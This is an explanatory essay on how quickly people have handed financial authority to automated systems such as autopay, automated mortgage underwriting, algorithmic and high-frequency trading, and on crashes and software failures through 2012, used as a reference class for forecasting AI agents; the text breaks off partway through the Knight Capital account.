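# How quickly people have let automated systems move money, and what that suggests for AI agents

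## What does it mean to give a machine authority over money?

Since the 1970s, people and firms have let machines place stock trades, pay household bills, approve loans and manage savings. These machines have financial authority, the power to commit or move someone's money without asking that person each time. A bank's computer has some of this authority when it pays a tenant's rent on the first of every month, because the tenant agreed once and isn't asked again. AI agents are the newest candidates for this authority. They are programs built on a general AI model that take actions towards a goal somebody has given them. *The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), predicts that consumers will soon have agents acting on their behalf. How quickly people trusted the earlier machines is one of the few pieces of evidence on how quickly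 they might trust AI agents.

Authority over money can be split among several parties. Someone sets the rule, someone starts the transaction, someone approves it, someone can stop or reverse it, and someone bears the loss if it goes wrong.

Autopay, for example, pays recurring bills from a bank account or card under a standing authorisation, which the customer gives once and which covers many later payments. Under the US regulation, published in the eCFR as *Preauthorized transfers*, the customer sets the rule by signing the authorisation or authenticating it in a similar way. The biller then usually starts each payment, and nobody approves it individually. The customer can stop a payment by telling the bank, in writing or by phone, at least three business days before the scheduled date. If the bank asks for written confirmation of a phone order and doesn't get it, the order lapses after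 14 days. The contract wording in Law Insider's *Notice of Varying Amounts Sample Clauses* makes the bank liable for losses if it receives a stop order in time and pays anyway. Lenders may not make autopay a condition of a loan, except for overdraft credit, so the customer gives this authority voluntarily, at least in law.

With a US mortgage, an underwriter at the lender gives the final approval, but government-backed programmes take most of the credit risk on the loans they cover.

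### Four degrees of authority

Machines can hold more or less of this power. Four degrees are enough to sort most cases.

| Degree | What the machine does | What the person still does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Offers advice and moves no money | Decides, then carries out the decision | A banking app points out a savings account with a better rate |
| Acts after approval | Prepares a transaction and completes it on a yes | Approves each transaction | An app fills in a transfer and waits for a tap |
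| Acts alone within limits | Completes transactions on terms that a person fixed beforehand | Sets the terms, watches, can stop it | Autopay sends the same rent every month |
| Acts alone and sets the details | Chooses what to buy or pay, how much and when | Gives a goal and looks at the results | A robo-advisor chooses, buys and rebalances a customer's investments |

The line between the last two rows is fuzzy, since a robo-advisor also works inside a risk setting the customer picked. A workable test is whether the person knows, before the money moves, how much will go and to whom. They know this with the rent but generally not with the robo-advisor.

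One product can fall on both sides of that test. Autopay for a fixed rent is a plain case of acting within limits. Autopay for a power bill isn't, because the customer knows the payee and roughly the date, but the utility's billing system sets the amount. Under the US regulation, when a payment will differ from the previous one or from the amount the customer authorised, the biller or the bank must send written notice of the amount and date at least 10 days ahead. The customer may choose to be notified only about payments outside a set range. A household that picks a range of $60 to $140 would get no notice of a $120 bill but would be warned about a $210 one. The $210 still leaves the account unless someone in the household steps in, because the range only determines which payments trigger a notice and doesn't cap what the biller can take. The warning also depends on the biller. According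 to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the bank that holds the account does not break the rule if the biller fails to send it.

Mills uses a longer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, which sorts systems by the role left to the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Mills's examples run from an AI that summarises a product's terms, through one that plans an account switch and asks for preferences, to one that executes approved actions and logs them for review. The scale is uneven when applied to money. The first three roles all amount to recommending, because the machine moves nothing, while the observer role covers both the fixed rent and the robo-advisor. The paper also points out that autonomy is a design choice. With the same capabilities and surroundings, a developer can build an agent that asks constantly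 or one that hardly asks at all. This matters a good deal for forecasting, because better software makes wider authority possible but somebody still has to grant it.

Banks limit their staff's authority in much the same way. The *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) from the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, found that in 2022, 89% of small banks and 85% of large ones let the first person in the approval chain approve a $25,000 small-business loan alone. For a $1 million loan, those shares fell to 12% and 32%. Limits by amount are an ordinary way to delegate to people, and they are easy to apply to software.

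### Use is not authority

Lenders put most ordinary US mortgage applications through automated underwriting, software that decides or recommends whether an application meets lending rules. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) studied applications from 2018 and 2019 for standard 30-year fixed-rate loans, excluding very large ones, and found that nearly 90% had gone through one of the three main government-backed systems. The software's recommendation does not bind the lender, and a human underwriter makes the decision. The underwriter may turn down an application that passed if the property appraisal came in low, or accept one that failed if the applicant has a good explanation for an old missed payment.

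The same data give some idea of how much the underwriters decided for themselves. Lenders' denial rate was 9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants. The software takes no account of race, though it recommended against Black applicants more often because of differences in credit scores, debts and similar factors. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points, when it would have been zero if underwriters had simply followed the software. Adding detailed controls for credit score, debt, income, loan size and the lender itself reduced it to 2 points, and Bhutta and colleagues argue that risk factors missing from their data explain at least part of what remains. So the lenders were applying their own standards, which were stricter on average than the software's. This is a little surprising because the government carries most of the credit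 risk. One explanation Bhutta and colleagues offer is that lenders fear having to take back a bad loan or being sued over it.

The FDIC's survey of small-business lending shows that many more US banks use new technology than let it approve loans, so the adoption rate depends on what counts as adoption. In 2022, 31% of banks used new financial technology somewhere in the lending process, but only 8% used it for underwriting and decisions. About one in ten had a credit-scoring system that could automate at least part of the underwriting for some loans other than credit cards. Fewer than one in thirty let such a system approve loans automatically, and fewer than one in a hundred would let it approve a loan of $250,000.

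Those figures are all shares of banks, and each bank counts equally regardless of size. Large banks were much more likely than small ones to use the technology in underwriting (27% versus 7%), so the share of loans it was used on could be much higher than the share of banks that used it. An adoption share is the part of a stated total that the automated system handles, so readers need to know the total to interpret it.

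Surveys of AI in finance need the same care. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), run jointly with the FCA, 75% of the 118 firms that replied said they used AI, but they described only 2% of their AI use cases as making fully autonomous decisions. One figure is a share of firms and the other a share of use cases, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are far apart. They are also two years old, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that an updated survey is under way. Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of surveyed financial firms were at some stage of adopting AI and 52% were at some stage of adopting agents. More than half of that 52% were still running pilots, and the figure counts firms whose agents draft internal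 reports the same as firms whose agents make payments.

People can also appear to have more authority than they do. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. An underwriter who always agrees with the software still has authority on paper but has in practice handed it over. One natural check is to look for overrides, which are human decisions that reverse or replace the system's. Frequent overrides, like those in the mortgage data, are good evidence that people still decide. Rare ones are harder to interpret, because the software may be very good or the people may have stopped looking.

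### Measuring how fast authority spreads

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(-b(t - m)))

Here t is the year, share(t) is the adoption share in that year, and K is the ceiling on that share. The midpoint m is the year in which the share reaches half of K, and b is the speed of growth. The exponential term is very large long before m, which keeps the share close to zero, and it shrinks toward zero long after m, so the share settles near K.

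In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) made early use of the curve for this purpose. He fitted it to the spread of hybrid seed among US corn growers, separately for each state and crop-reporting district, which reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when the seed arrived, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. He measured hybrid seed's share of corn acreage, as Stokey (2018) explains in *Technology Diffusion*, and dated arrival from the year that share reached 10%.

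Duration is usually measured as the time the share takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which depends only on b. The share reaches 0.1K when the exponential term equals 9, at t = m - ln(9)/b, or about m - 2.2/b. It reaches 0.9K when the term equals 1/9, at about m + 2.2/b. The rise therefore takes about 4.4/b years.

Suppose a hypothetical bill-paying service has a ceiling of 60% of households, a midpoint in 2010 and b = 0.44. It would go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling in 4.4/0.44 = 10 years, so its share of households would rise from 6% in 2005 to 54% in 2015. If b were 0.22, the same rise would take 20 years. The time real financial systems take to spread has varied by more than a factor of two, from about five years for some to decades for others.

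*The 'b's' Knees*, Levinson's 2026 note on these curves, makes clear that the start and end of the "fast" phase are matters of convention. Another common rule starts and ends the phase where the curve's third derivative is zero, at about 21% and 79% of the ceiling. By that rule, the invented service's fast phase lasted six years instead of ten, with no change in what any household did.

The other caution is that early data reveal little about the ceiling. Consider a second invented service with the same b of 0.44, but a ceiling of 30% of households and a midpoint about a year and a half earlier. In 2000 both services have about 0.7% of households. In 2004 the first has 4.0% and the second 3.7%, a difference that a household survey could easily miss. Yet the first eventually levels off at twice the share of the second. Anyone who fits an S-curve to a young technology therefore largely has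 to assume the ceiling, using evidence from outside the curve.

One way to estimate how quickly people will give AI agents authority over money is to look at a reference class, a set of past cases used to forecast a new one. For example, someone planning a kitchen renovation can estimate how long it will take from the last thirty renovations on the street instead of adding up the planned steps. For AI agents, the obvious class is the earlier automated systems that received authority over money: autopay, automated underwriting, robo-advisors and algorithmic trading, in which software decides when, where or how to place orders. For each, a forecaster can measure the highest share of its own total, such as all bill payments or all trades, that automation reached and how quickly it got there. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are included. A forecaster who looked only at trading firms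 would probably expect something quite different from one who looked only at households paying their electricity bills, and an AI agent may resemble neither.

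## How did computers come to place most stock trades?

In 1975, when Congress told regulators to link US stock exchanges into a national market, people did almost all the work of trading a share. An investor phoned a broker, whose firm sent the order to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). There a specialist, the dealer in charge of that stock, matched buyers with sellers and traded for his own account when one side was missing. By 2012 virtually every US stock order went through software from start to finish, according to Larry Tabb's *Written Testimony to the United States Senate* (2012). Tabb founded TABB Group, a research firm whose clients included brokers, exchanges and trading firms, so he was not a neutral witness, but regulators described the same change. Software took over one task at a time, and most of these steps made the next one more worthwhile.

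### Carrying orders and choosing baskets

The NYSE began delivering orders electronically in 1976 with Designated Order Turnaround (DOT), which sent small orders from a broker's office straight to the specialist's post. DOT replaced the people who had carried those orders, but investors still chose the stock, the amount and the moment, and the specialist still set the price.

Program trading, which grew in the 1980s, let software determine which shares to trade and how many, using formulas that people chose. A program trade is one instruction covering a whole basket of stocks, and the NYSE counted any basket of 15 or more stocks worth at least $1 million. Much program trading was index arbitrage. If a futures contract on a share index trades at 301 while the shares in the index cost 300, and buying and holding those shares until the contract expires costs 0.6, a firm can buy the shares, sell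 the contract and lock in a profit of 0.4. Computers watched for such gaps and calculated the order for each stock, and DOT delivered hundreds of orders at once. In a related technique, portfolio insurance, a formula determined how much pension funds should sell as the market fell. Portfolio insurance lost most of its customers after the crash of October 1987, while index arbitrage continued.

### Matching buyers with sellers

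Electronic trading venues spread in the 1990s, mainly in shares listed on Nasdaq, which never had a trading floor. Software on venues such as Island paired the highest offer to buy with the lowest offer to sell, taking the earliest order first when prices were equal. Previously, dealers had decided whom to trade with and at what price. In 1996, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, helped the new venues with rules requiring dealers to show the public any better prices they were posting there.

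According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), trading in Nasdaq shares had by 2010 been highly automated for more than a decade, while trading in NYSE-listed shares stayed mostly manual until October 2006. Both markets could buy the same computers, so technology can't explain a gap of roughly ten years. The NYSE handled about 80% of the trading in the shares it listed and had little reason to change. When TABB interviewed traders at large investment institutions in 2004, 71% named the NYSE's specialists and market structure as their biggest difficulty in trading US shares.

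### Slicing large orders

US share prices used to move in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. In early 2001 the exchanges switched to steps of one cent. Orders were then spread across more prices, so far fewer shares were available at the best one, and a big order was more likely to move the price against the trader who placed it.

A fund manager who wanted 30,000 IBM shares might once have hired a floor broker to buy a few at a time through the day, using his own judgement. Software could do this more cheaply. Many of the programs aim at the volume-weighted average price, the average that everyone paid that day with larger trades counting for more:

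VWAP = sum of (price × shares) / sum of shares

To stay close to it, the program trades in proportion to the market's usual volume at each time of day. If 15% of a day's IBM volume normally changes hands in the first half-hour, the program tries to buy 4,500 of the 30,000 shares in that half-hour, perhaps in 45 orders of 100 shares. The manager still chooses the stock, the total number of shares and usually the worst acceptable price, while the software chooses the timing, size and price of each order. Sussman (2009), then TABB's research director, told the Senate that traders were writing into code a decision they used to leave to floor brokers. The average US trade shrank from about 1,500 shares in 1997 to about 300 in 2012, by Tabb's figures.

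### Automated quotes in 2003, and what they did to trading costs

Until 2003, clerks at the NYSE specialists' posts typed in the best buying and selling prices by hand, and they could barely keep up. The exchange then installed software called autoquote, which published a new quote whenever the list of waiting orders changed. Specialists could still post quotes themselves and still executed most trades manually, so software took over only the decision of when to publish a new price. But traders' algorithms relied on those quotes and could now react much sooner.

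Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used this change to test whether algorithms made shares cheaper to trade. Trading costs fell as algorithmic trading grew between 2001 and 2005, but either could have caused the other, or something else could have caused both. The exchange introduced Autoquote in stages, so stocks still waiting for it provided a comparison. Six large, active stocks got it on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others followed over the next two months, and the rest got it on 27 May.

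The researchers couldn't see which orders came from software. They counted electronic messages instead, meaning orders, cancellations and trade reports, because algorithms send and cancel far more orders than people do. Their measure was:

A = -(dollar volume / 100) / number of messages

A rises toward zero as messages multiply relative to trading. For the largest fifth of stocks, trading per message fell from about $7,000 in early 2001 to about $1,100 at the end of 2005, which took A from -70 to -11. They then followed 1,082 stocks daily from December 2002 to July 2003 and estimated:

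spread(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + βA(i,t) + controls + error

The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices for stock i on day t, which an investor in a hurry has to pay. They measured half of it, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The term a(i) accounts for lasting differences between stocks, and g(t) for anything that affected the whole market that day. Instead of the raw value of A, they used only the part predicted by the arrival of autoquote, so the result can't be explained by cheap trading attracting the algorithms.

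For the largest fifth of stocks, each $100 drop in trading per message narrowed the quoted half-spread by 0.52 basis points, about 10% of its average of 5.31. The spread also narrowed for the second-largest fifth. The estimate can hold only for small changes, because a typical swing in trading per message over the five years was $1,120, which would imply a change of 5.8 basis points, more than the entire average half-spread.

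In a simpler comparison of large stocks, the half-spread that investors actually paid was 0.17 basis points lower with autoquote than without it. At the average share price of $45.90, that saves less than a tenth of a cent per share, or about $23 on the 30,000-share order. For the smaller three-fifths of stocks, the estimate of β was indistinguishable from zero. Most small stocks got autoquote on the final date, which left little to compare them with, and algorithms may also have traded them less.

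Traders who posted quotes earned more per trade after autoquote, which surprised the researchers because competition between algorithms should have cut their earnings. The likely reason is that software withdrew out-of-date prices before better-informed traders could take advantage of them, and few firms yet had good enough algorithms to compete the gain away. Later evidence also links automated trading to lower trading costs. In *What do we know about high-frequency trading?*, Jones (2013) reviewed studies of other changes in market structure and found that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, improved virtually every time such a change brought in more high-speed trading.

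The message count can't be used to measure the share of trading that was automated, because it also rises when the same firms cancel orders more often. In the most active stocks it rose by about 50% as autoquote arrived, and people are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a few months.

### Rules that rewarded speed

An older "trade-through" rule discouraged venues from trading at a worse price than another venue was showing. It protected quotes on the NYSE's floor as well as electronic ones, so a fast electronic venue could have to wait for people on the floor to respond. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005 and took effect in 2007, removed the protection for manual quotes. To keep its quotes protected, the NYSE had to make them available automatically, which it began doing in October 2006. From then on, software could accept an incoming order without a specialist's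 agreement, and brokers' routing programs decided where to send it.

Trading in NYSE-listed stocks changed quickly in the late 2000s, according to SEC figures. The NYSE's share of trading volume in these stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. Over the same period, its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds. The number of trades a day in these stocks rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in 2009.

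Competition between venues also made speed more valuable than size. Tabb explained that on a single exchange, a large order at the front of the queue has to be filled before anyone behind it can trade at that price. With several venues, rivals can trade on another one instead, so traders do better with small orders that they can move quickly.

High-frequency trading suited these conditions well. It is algorithmic trading for a firm's own account at very high speed, with positions held briefly. A common strategy is to repeatedly offer to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.01, collecting the penny plus a small rebate from the exchange. Firms doing this may cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second. Brogaard (2010) estimated in *High Frequency Trading and Its Impact on Market Quality* that such firms earned about three-quarters of a cent per $100 traded, roughly a seventh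 of what traditional dealers made. People choose the strategy and the limits on losses, but the software decides whether to buy or sell at all, which is more authority than it had at any earlier step.

### How large the share became

Public trading records don't show whether a person or a program decided on an order, so figures for computers' share of trading are estimates. The consultancy Aite Group made an early one for 2006. TABB's estimates are the best known, and they reached the public through Mackenzie's *High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (2009), Brattle's *High Frequency Trading* (2011) and WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*. Later figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016), from Greenwich, a research firm that surveys investment institutions, and from *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (2025)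 by O'Connor, who works for the broker Liquidnet.

| Year | Share | What it is a share of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 30% | US share volume, high-frequency | TABB, in Mackenzie |
| 2006 | About 33% | US and EU stock trades, all algorithmic | Aite Group |
| 2009 | 61% | US share volume, high-frequency | TABB, in WatersTechnology |
| 2010 | 56% | Value of US stock trades, high-frequency | TABB, in Brattle |
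| 2012 | 51% | US shares traded daily, high-frequency | TABB, in WatersTechnology |
| 2016 | About 55% | US share volume, high-frequency | Congressional Research Service |
| 2025 | About 45% | US share volume, high-frequency firms and other non-bank market makers | O'Connor |
| Early 2026 | Nearly 40% | Institutional investors' own orders, sent through algorithms | Greenwich |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. High-frequency trading is one kind of algorithmic trading, so these figures would mean that it made up nearly all algorithmic trading at a time when most large brokers were also selling institutions programs that split large orders into smaller ones. In 2008, Hendershott and colleagues cited a forecast that all algorithmic trading would reach perhaps half of US volume by 2010. In January 2010, the SEC reported that estimates for high-frequency firms alone were typically 50%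 or higher.

TABB estimates that high-frequency traders' share of trading doubled from 2005 to 2009, then slipped back to about half. If the ceiling is around 55%, the share was a little over half the ceiling in 2005 and had reached it by 2009. On a logistic curve, that implies the share rose from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in about eight years or less, though this is a rough estimate from two data points.

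High-frequency firms' share of trading has a ceiling near half because they are mostly intermediaries. When a firm buys from one investor and sells to another, it is on two of the four sides of those trades, so such firms can't account for more than 50% of all buying and selling unless they also trade with each other. Competition probably helped limit their share too. Third Way's *The Need For Speed* reports an estimate by the broker Rosenblatt Securities that the industry's profits fell from $5 billion in 2009 to $1 billion in 2012.

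A 45% share of trading in 2025 would still be nearly 8 billion shares a day, based on the record average daily volume of 17.6 billion reported in Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). Ordinary investors were also unusually active. *Retail Trading Insights*, from the US exchange operator MEMX, attributes 30% to 37% of daily volume to them, and in June 2025 wholesalers, the firms that fill most retail orders, handled 34% of all volume. When a person buys ten shares on a phone, a wholesaler's software typically decides the price and takes the other side, so the percentages for "retail" and "market makers" overlap.

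### Why estimates for 2009 run from 40% to 73%

TABB published three figures for high-frequency trading's share of US stock trading in 2009. The first, which Mackenzie reported in July, was "as much as 73 per cent". In September the firm cut this to 70%, conceding in Mondo Visione's *New TABB Group Research On US Equity High-Frequency Trading* (2009) that the exact share was debatable because definitions were unclear and evidence was thin. It later lowered the figure to 61%. The lowest estimate for that year in *High-Frequency Trading* is 40%.

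Estimates of high-frequency traders' share of trading depend largely on which firms are counted. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that neither of the two main US market regulators had defined high-frequency trading. Brogaard used a list of 26 firms that Nasdaq had identified, which left out small firms, the trading desks of big banks, and firms that sent their orders through others. A wider list would have given a higher share.

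How to count a trade matters just as much. Brogaard found that the 26 firms took part in 68.5% of the dollar volume in his sample of 120 stocks on Nasdaq, and he estimated 77% for the whole market. A trade "involves" them if they are on either side. If they account for a fraction p of all buying and selling, and trade with each other only as often as chance would bring about, then:

share of trades involving them = 1 - (1 - p)²

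If high-frequency traders traded with each other as often as chance predicts, they could be on at least one side of 68.5% of trades while doing only about 44% of the buying and selling. Brogaard found that they traded with each other less often than that, which would put their share lower still, though it can't be below 34%, half of 68.5%. So the same trades could accurately be reported as either 68.5% or about 40% high-frequency.

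Brattle's figure of over 70% is a share of trading on exchanges, but about a quarter of US volume in September 2009 took place away from any venue that showed its prices publicly. If high-frequency firms had accounted for 70% of the volume on public venues and none of the rest, their share of all volume would have been 52%.

European data confirm that estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market can vary widely with the definition alone. *HFT activity in EU equity markets* (2014), by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, examined May 2013 trading in 100 stocks from nine countries. High-frequency trading made up 24% of the value traded when defined by firms' main business, and 43% when defined by how briefly orders lasted.

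### London, currencies, options and bonds

London's stock exchange emptied its trading floor after the reforms of 1986, two decades before the NYSE automated its own, but high-frequency trading still had a smaller share of the market there than in the US. The exchange put it at 33% of order-book trades and 32% of their value in the first quarter of 2010, according to WatersTechnology's *Predatory Algorithms On the Prowl*. TABB put the US share at 56% of value that year. Rival venues became a serious presence in Europe only after new EU rules in 2007, so traders had less to gain from racing between them. Britain also taxes most share purchases at 0.5%, more than 60 times what Brogaard estimates a high-frequency firm makes per dollar traded. Approved market makers are exempt, but other fast traders have to find a way round the tax.

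Currencies have no central exchange, and for a long time banks quoted prices to each other by phone or typed them into a terminal. EBS, one of the two main electronic venues for trading between banks, opened to computer-generated orders in 2003. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of about 60% of its euro-dollar volume. Adoption after 2003 was as fast as in US shares. But a 2009 study by Chaboud and colleagues, which Brogaard summarises, found that human orders accounted for more of the movement in exchange rates than algorithmic orders did.

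Options were harder to automate because a single share can have hundreds of contracts, each with its own price and expiry date, and many of them rarely trade. In the years before 2010, people still handled most US share options, according to WatersTechnology's *Majority of Options Trading Automated by 2010*, which reports a TABB forecast that algorithms would reach 35% of order flow by then. Corporate bonds are even harder. One company may have dozens of different bonds outstanding, and some go weeks without a trade, so a program often has no current price to react to. Investors usually ask several dealers for a quote, and as late as 2022 they did less than half of US investment-grade corporate bond trading electronically, even counting trades that people agreed on a screen.

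In 2009 Robert Iati of TABB predicted that, barring a sharp change in regulation, high-frequency trading would become as dominant in markets worldwide as it was in US shares. In 2016 it still made up only about 40% of trading in European shares, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Machine learning and language models at trading firms

Most of the software described so far follows rules that people wrote, but professional firms have also traded for years with machine-learning systems, which work out their own rules from data. JPMorgan began using one in 2017 to carry out clients' orders in European shares. Through trial and error on simulated and past trades, it learned how to split an order and when to send the pieces. In 2023 the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type in which a similar system adjusts how many thousandths of a second an order must wait before it can trade. In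 both cases the client has already chosen the stock and the amount.

Other firms use models to choose what to buy. XTX Markets, a London firm that trades shares, currencies and bonds for its own account, uses machine learning to forecast prices and trades on the forecasts automatically. Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge funds, launched a fund of about $2 billion in 2024 that makes its decisions mainly by machine learning, under human supervision. Firms seldom disclose how much of their trading is decided by such models, so there is no estimate of their share comparable to TABB's.

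Language models have mostly been used at an earlier stage. They are too slow for high-frequency trading, where a quote may last less than a second, but they are good at reading documents and writing code. In 2025 the hedge fund manager Man Group described a system that generates trading strategies, programs them and tests them on past prices. A committee of people reviews each strategy before it trades with clients' money, so the language model only recommends strategies. Once approved, a strategy can place orders without further human approval.

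Many investment institutions are still handing smaller decisions over to software. Greenwich found that 36% of their trading desks use an "algo wheel", up four percentage points in a year. The wheel chooses which broker's algorithm gets each order, which traders used to do themselves.

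## Did crashes and software failures slow automated trading?

Software came to handle most US stock trading despite several public failures. If accidents discourage people from using software, its share of trading should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly, after each failure. Official investigators have reconstructed four of these failures almost minute by minute, showing what the software could do on its own, who could have stopped it and what changed afterwards.

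### October 1987: portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance used a computer model to calculate how much of a pension fund should be in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The model called for buying shares as prices rose and selling them as prices fell. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed to investigate the 1987 crash, found that a typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. The firms that ran the models usually sold index futures, which was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares.

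The software had less authority than a modern trading program. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains that the firms ran their models from time to time and then traded in batches. People carried out the sales that the formulas recommended. But by October 1987 the formulas covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, an amount that had grown more than fourfold that year, and they all recommended selling at the same time.

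Bad US trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers set off the first selling on Wednesday 14 October. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%. If the insurers had followed their models, they would have sold at least $12 billion (20% of $60 billion), but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that these sales were coming, and some sold first.

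On Monday the NYSE opened with almost $500 million of sell orders already waiting in DOT, its electronic order system. One institution sold 13 batches of shares, each worth nearly $100 million, before stopping at about 2 p.m. Around the same time, delays in DOT drove away many index arbitrageurs, who had been buying cheap futures and selling shares against them. Futures prices then dropped far below share prices, which frightened off potential share buyers. The Dow Jones index lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed down 508 points, or 22.6%. US shares had lost about $1 trillion in value in four trading days.

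Any pension fund could have told its insurer to stop selling, and the exchanges could have halted all trading. On Tuesday morning the NYSE took a narrower step and barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account. This kept out some of the few remaining buyers of futures, and futures prices fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. Chicago's main futures exchange then suspended trading, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The Dow recovered later that afternoon as large companies announced they would buy back their own shares.

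Investigators disagreed about how much the formulas mattered. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, blamed an abrupt change in investors' outlook, and its staff concluded in the *Summary of Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) that technical trading strategies had not started the fall. Investigators disagreed partly because they counted different things. The task force put portfolio insurers at over 40% of Monday's futures volume, excluding market makers. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* puts them at 12% to 24% of all selling in the main futures contract. On the NYSE, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of the $21 billion traded. The formulas probably made the fall faster and deeper, but most sellers were not following one.

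The task force recommended circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading when prices move by more than a set amount. From October 1988, a 250-point fall in the Dow stopped US stock trading for an hour and a 400-point fall stopped it for two. Now a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index brings a 15-minute pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Circuit breakers stopped the market on one day in 1997 and four days in March 2020. A market-wide halt applies to both people and software, and both can trade as before once it ends.

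The NYSE also wrote a rule limiting one kind of computerised trading, index arbitrage, on volatile days. From 1990, once the Dow had moved 50 points in a day, index arbitrageurs could sell into a falling market only after the price had ticked up, and could buy into a rising one only after it had ticked down. Fifty points was about 1.7% of the Dow in 1990 but only about 0.5% by early 1999, when the exchange changed the trigger to 2%. The NYSE dropped the rule in November 2007, arguing that it no longer suited the market. High-frequency trading was growing fastest in the years around then.

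### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

On an afternoon when investors were worried about European debt, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company could have sold the contracts in one negotiated block, passed them to a broker or had its own trader manage the sale. It chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

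This instruction is flawed because volume can rise without any new buyers arriving. Suppose 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000, the algorithm sells 18,000 in the following minute.

Something similar happened after the sale began at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts and soon sold them. According to the regulators' official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the volume, but rarely held more than three or four thousand at a time. The selling algorithm sped up as volume rose. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading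 restarted.

Individual shares had no such pause. Many trading firms had switched off their programs as prices swung, leaving hardly any offers to buy. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000, according to official findings quoted by TraderPlanet. The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points, which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion according to CNNMoney (2010), and closed 348 points down. Exchanges cancelled the trades that were more than 60% off, but sales at a 40% or 50% discount stood.

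The fund company could have set a minimum price or switched the algorithm off at any time in the roughly 20 minutes it ran. In the previous 12 months, it had made a sale at least as large using traders as well as software, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The problem seems to have been more than timing, since any large seller with the same settings would have caused the same feedback in a thin market. Daly's *The Telltale Trade*, however, treated the episode as one badly timed order that could have happened to anyone. The sale was also not the only cause. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, saw "no one culprit" in *Crash Cart* (2010), and in 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large fake orders to sell the same futures.

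The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger that day because the Dow fell by at most about 9%, and the lowest threshold was then 10%. Regulators later reduced it to 7%. They also began pausing trading in individual shares, first in a pilot scheme in June 2010 and then, from 2013, through price bands. For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, exchanges refuse any trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

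Price bands limit the price at which software can trade, but not what, when or how much it trades. They can also make trading harder. On 24 August 2015, when the market opened sharply lower, they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders struggled to value funds whose holdings or close substitutes had stopped trading.

### 1 August 2012: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, counting both its own trades and its customers'. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into pieces and sent the pieces to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to send pieces until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight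 moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once turned on Power Peg, so an order with that setting would trigger the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

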